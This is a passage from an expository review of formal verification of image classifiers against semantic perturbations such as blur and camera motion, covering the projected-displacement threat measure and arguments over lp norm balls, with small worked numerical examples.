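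VeeP left almost no gap between the largest change it could certify and the smallest change that fooled the network. It also certified ImageNet photographs without using random noise, though the network was AlexNet, a 2012 design that is small by current standards. Searching one or two dimensions thoroughly is feasible even when the image has 150,000 features.

### Blur and camera motion

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights come from a small grid called a kernel, and for motion blur they lie along the direction of motion. *Verification of Neural Networks against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (2024) makes the kernel a linear function of the strength of the effect, for camera shake, box blur and sharpening.

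The simplest such function mixes the original image with its fully blurred version. If s is the strength and x* is the blurred image, then

x′ = x + s(x* − x), with s between 0 and 1.

For example, a pixel of 0.8 between neighbours of 0.2 and 0.5 becomes 0.5 under a three-pixel average and 0.65 at half strength. The permitted images lie on a straight line, so a linear layer in front of the network can represent them exactly. The 2024 method also splits the range of s. It certified networks on standard benchmarks where the baseline could not certify any. If every weight in the kernel could vary separately, the problem would have many more dimensions, and a counterexample might not look like blur.

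Attackers can cause blur deliberately. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) bases four of its camera attacks on earlier work that blurred a camera's images by using sound to interfere with its stabilisation system. Such an attacker can blur the whole picture but cannot set individual pixels. *Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (2026) moves from verifying finished networks to training, and its main example is motion blur from a shaking camera.

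Some real blur is too complicated for a linear layer. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes the verification of an industrial wildfire detector whose manufacturer supplied a formula for the sensor's blur. Verifiers could not process the formula, so the developers trained a small network to approximate it. The network takes four inputs, two for position, one for the amount of blur and one for the target's intensity. They placed it in front of the detector and verified the two together. The proof therefore covers the approximation, not the manufacturer's formula. The developers consider the difference negligible compared with the sensor's noise, which is a reasonable engineering judgement but not part of the proof.

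In the MetaRoom benchmark from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), a camera in a room moves along one axis or turns around another, so a single number determines the image. To simplify the task, the benchmark gives verifiers only each pixel's lowest and highest values during the motion. This turns one parameter into 5,376 independent ranges, so a verifier may fail because of images that no camera position could produce. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* instead derives a formula for the pixel values in terms of the camera's three-dimensional position, then bounds each value by linear functions. It is designed for vision-based landing and applies to scenes that are mostly flat, such as traffic signs.

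### Measuring threat by direction

All these methods require someone to specify the cause of the changes in advance. Muthukumar and colleagues try to avoid this by asking which changes would alter what an image shows. They argue that the size of a perturbation should depend on its direction and on the image, and propose a measure called projected displacement.

A direction u is unsafe at an image x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Let g(x, u) be the distance at which that first happens. The threat of a perturbation δ is the largest value, over all unsafe directions u, of

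max(δ·u, 0) / g(x, u).

The numerator measures how far δ moves the image in the direction u. Moving the image away from another class adds no threat.

Under this definition, if δ changes the true label, then its own direction is unsafe and the label changes at or before the full length of δ, so the threat is at least 1. Unlike a large enough norm ball, a threat model with a threshold below 1 therefore never requires a classifier to keep its answer when the correct answer has changed.

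The true labels of all possible images are unknown, so in practice the method takes its unsafe directions from training images of other classes. Suppose x is (0.4, 0.7, 0.2) and a training image from another class is (0.2, 0.9, 0.1). The unit vector from x towards that image is (−2/3, 2/3, −1/3). Darkening all three features by 0.1 moves x along this direction by 0.033. Lowering the first and third by 0.1 while raising the second by 0.1 moves it by 0.167, so this change has five times the threat. The two perturbations have the same ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, but the new measure, unlike any ℓp norm, depends on whether features move in the same direction or in opposite ones.

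On ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues found that low-threat perturbations included noise, blur and compression with large ℓp norms, but not changes that altered the label. The measure needs no training and was competitive with DreamSim, a neural network tuned on human judgements of similarity. They also adapted AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, to the new threat model and used it to test, but not certify, classifiers from a public robustness leaderboard.

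Certificates for this threat model would be hard to obtain, even though the permitted set is convex. If the unsafe directions come from a finite number of training images, the set has flat sides, and some verifiers accept sets of this kind. But movement at right angles to all the unsafe directions is limited only by the pixel range. Bound propagation would therefore have to start from very wide ranges for most pixels, without a small set of parameters to split.

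### The defence of norm balls

Mangal and colleagues defend ℓp balls against two seemingly conflicting objections. One is that the balls are too small, because a real attacker need not stay inside them. The other is that they are too generous, because using every perturbation in a ball requires complete control over the classifier's input. Both objections apply to the attacker who uses sound to blur a camera's images.

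They reply that robustness within a small ball is a minimum requirement for using a classifier where security matters. If an imperceptible change to an image alters the prediction, the classifier is faulty, whatever caused the change. They also argue that semantic similarity cannot be formalised, so no list of causes can be complete. Projected displacement partly supports this second argument, because its exact definition depends on the true label of every possible image, and the practical version relies on the training data instead.

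The argument is most convincing for balls whose changes are imperceptible. An ℓ1 ball of radius 12 on CIFAR-10 includes visible changes, since it lets an attacker turn four black pixels white. Meeting the minimum requirement also implies little about larger semantic changes, since an ordinary change of lighting can be many times larger than the brightening that an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 covers.

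Mangal and colleagues also call ℓp robustness the "bedrock" for other kinds of robustness. This is true at least of the tools, since Semantify-NN and VeeP both rely on verifiers originally built for norm balls. But the certificates they produce are not interchangeable with ℓp certificates, because a certificate for brightness and contrast covers only a two-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space, and changing one pixel by a single step usually produces an image outside that surface.

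*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) compared motion blur alone with motion blur plus a small independent change to each pixel, using one linear layer for both. The combined change has the same form as a set of patterns with an ℓ∞ margin. Across blur angles, the verifier proved 156 to 185 cases safe for blur alone, but only 53 to 126 when the pixels could also vary. Looser bounds may explain some of the drop, but the verifier also found more counterexamples with the combined changes.

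If the only threat is a shaking camera, the blur certificate is the relevant one, and a small ℓ∞ margin can allow for sensor noise and errors in the blur model. An attacker who can edit the image file has no reason to choose blur, and a certificate for blur alone gives no guarantee against other edits.
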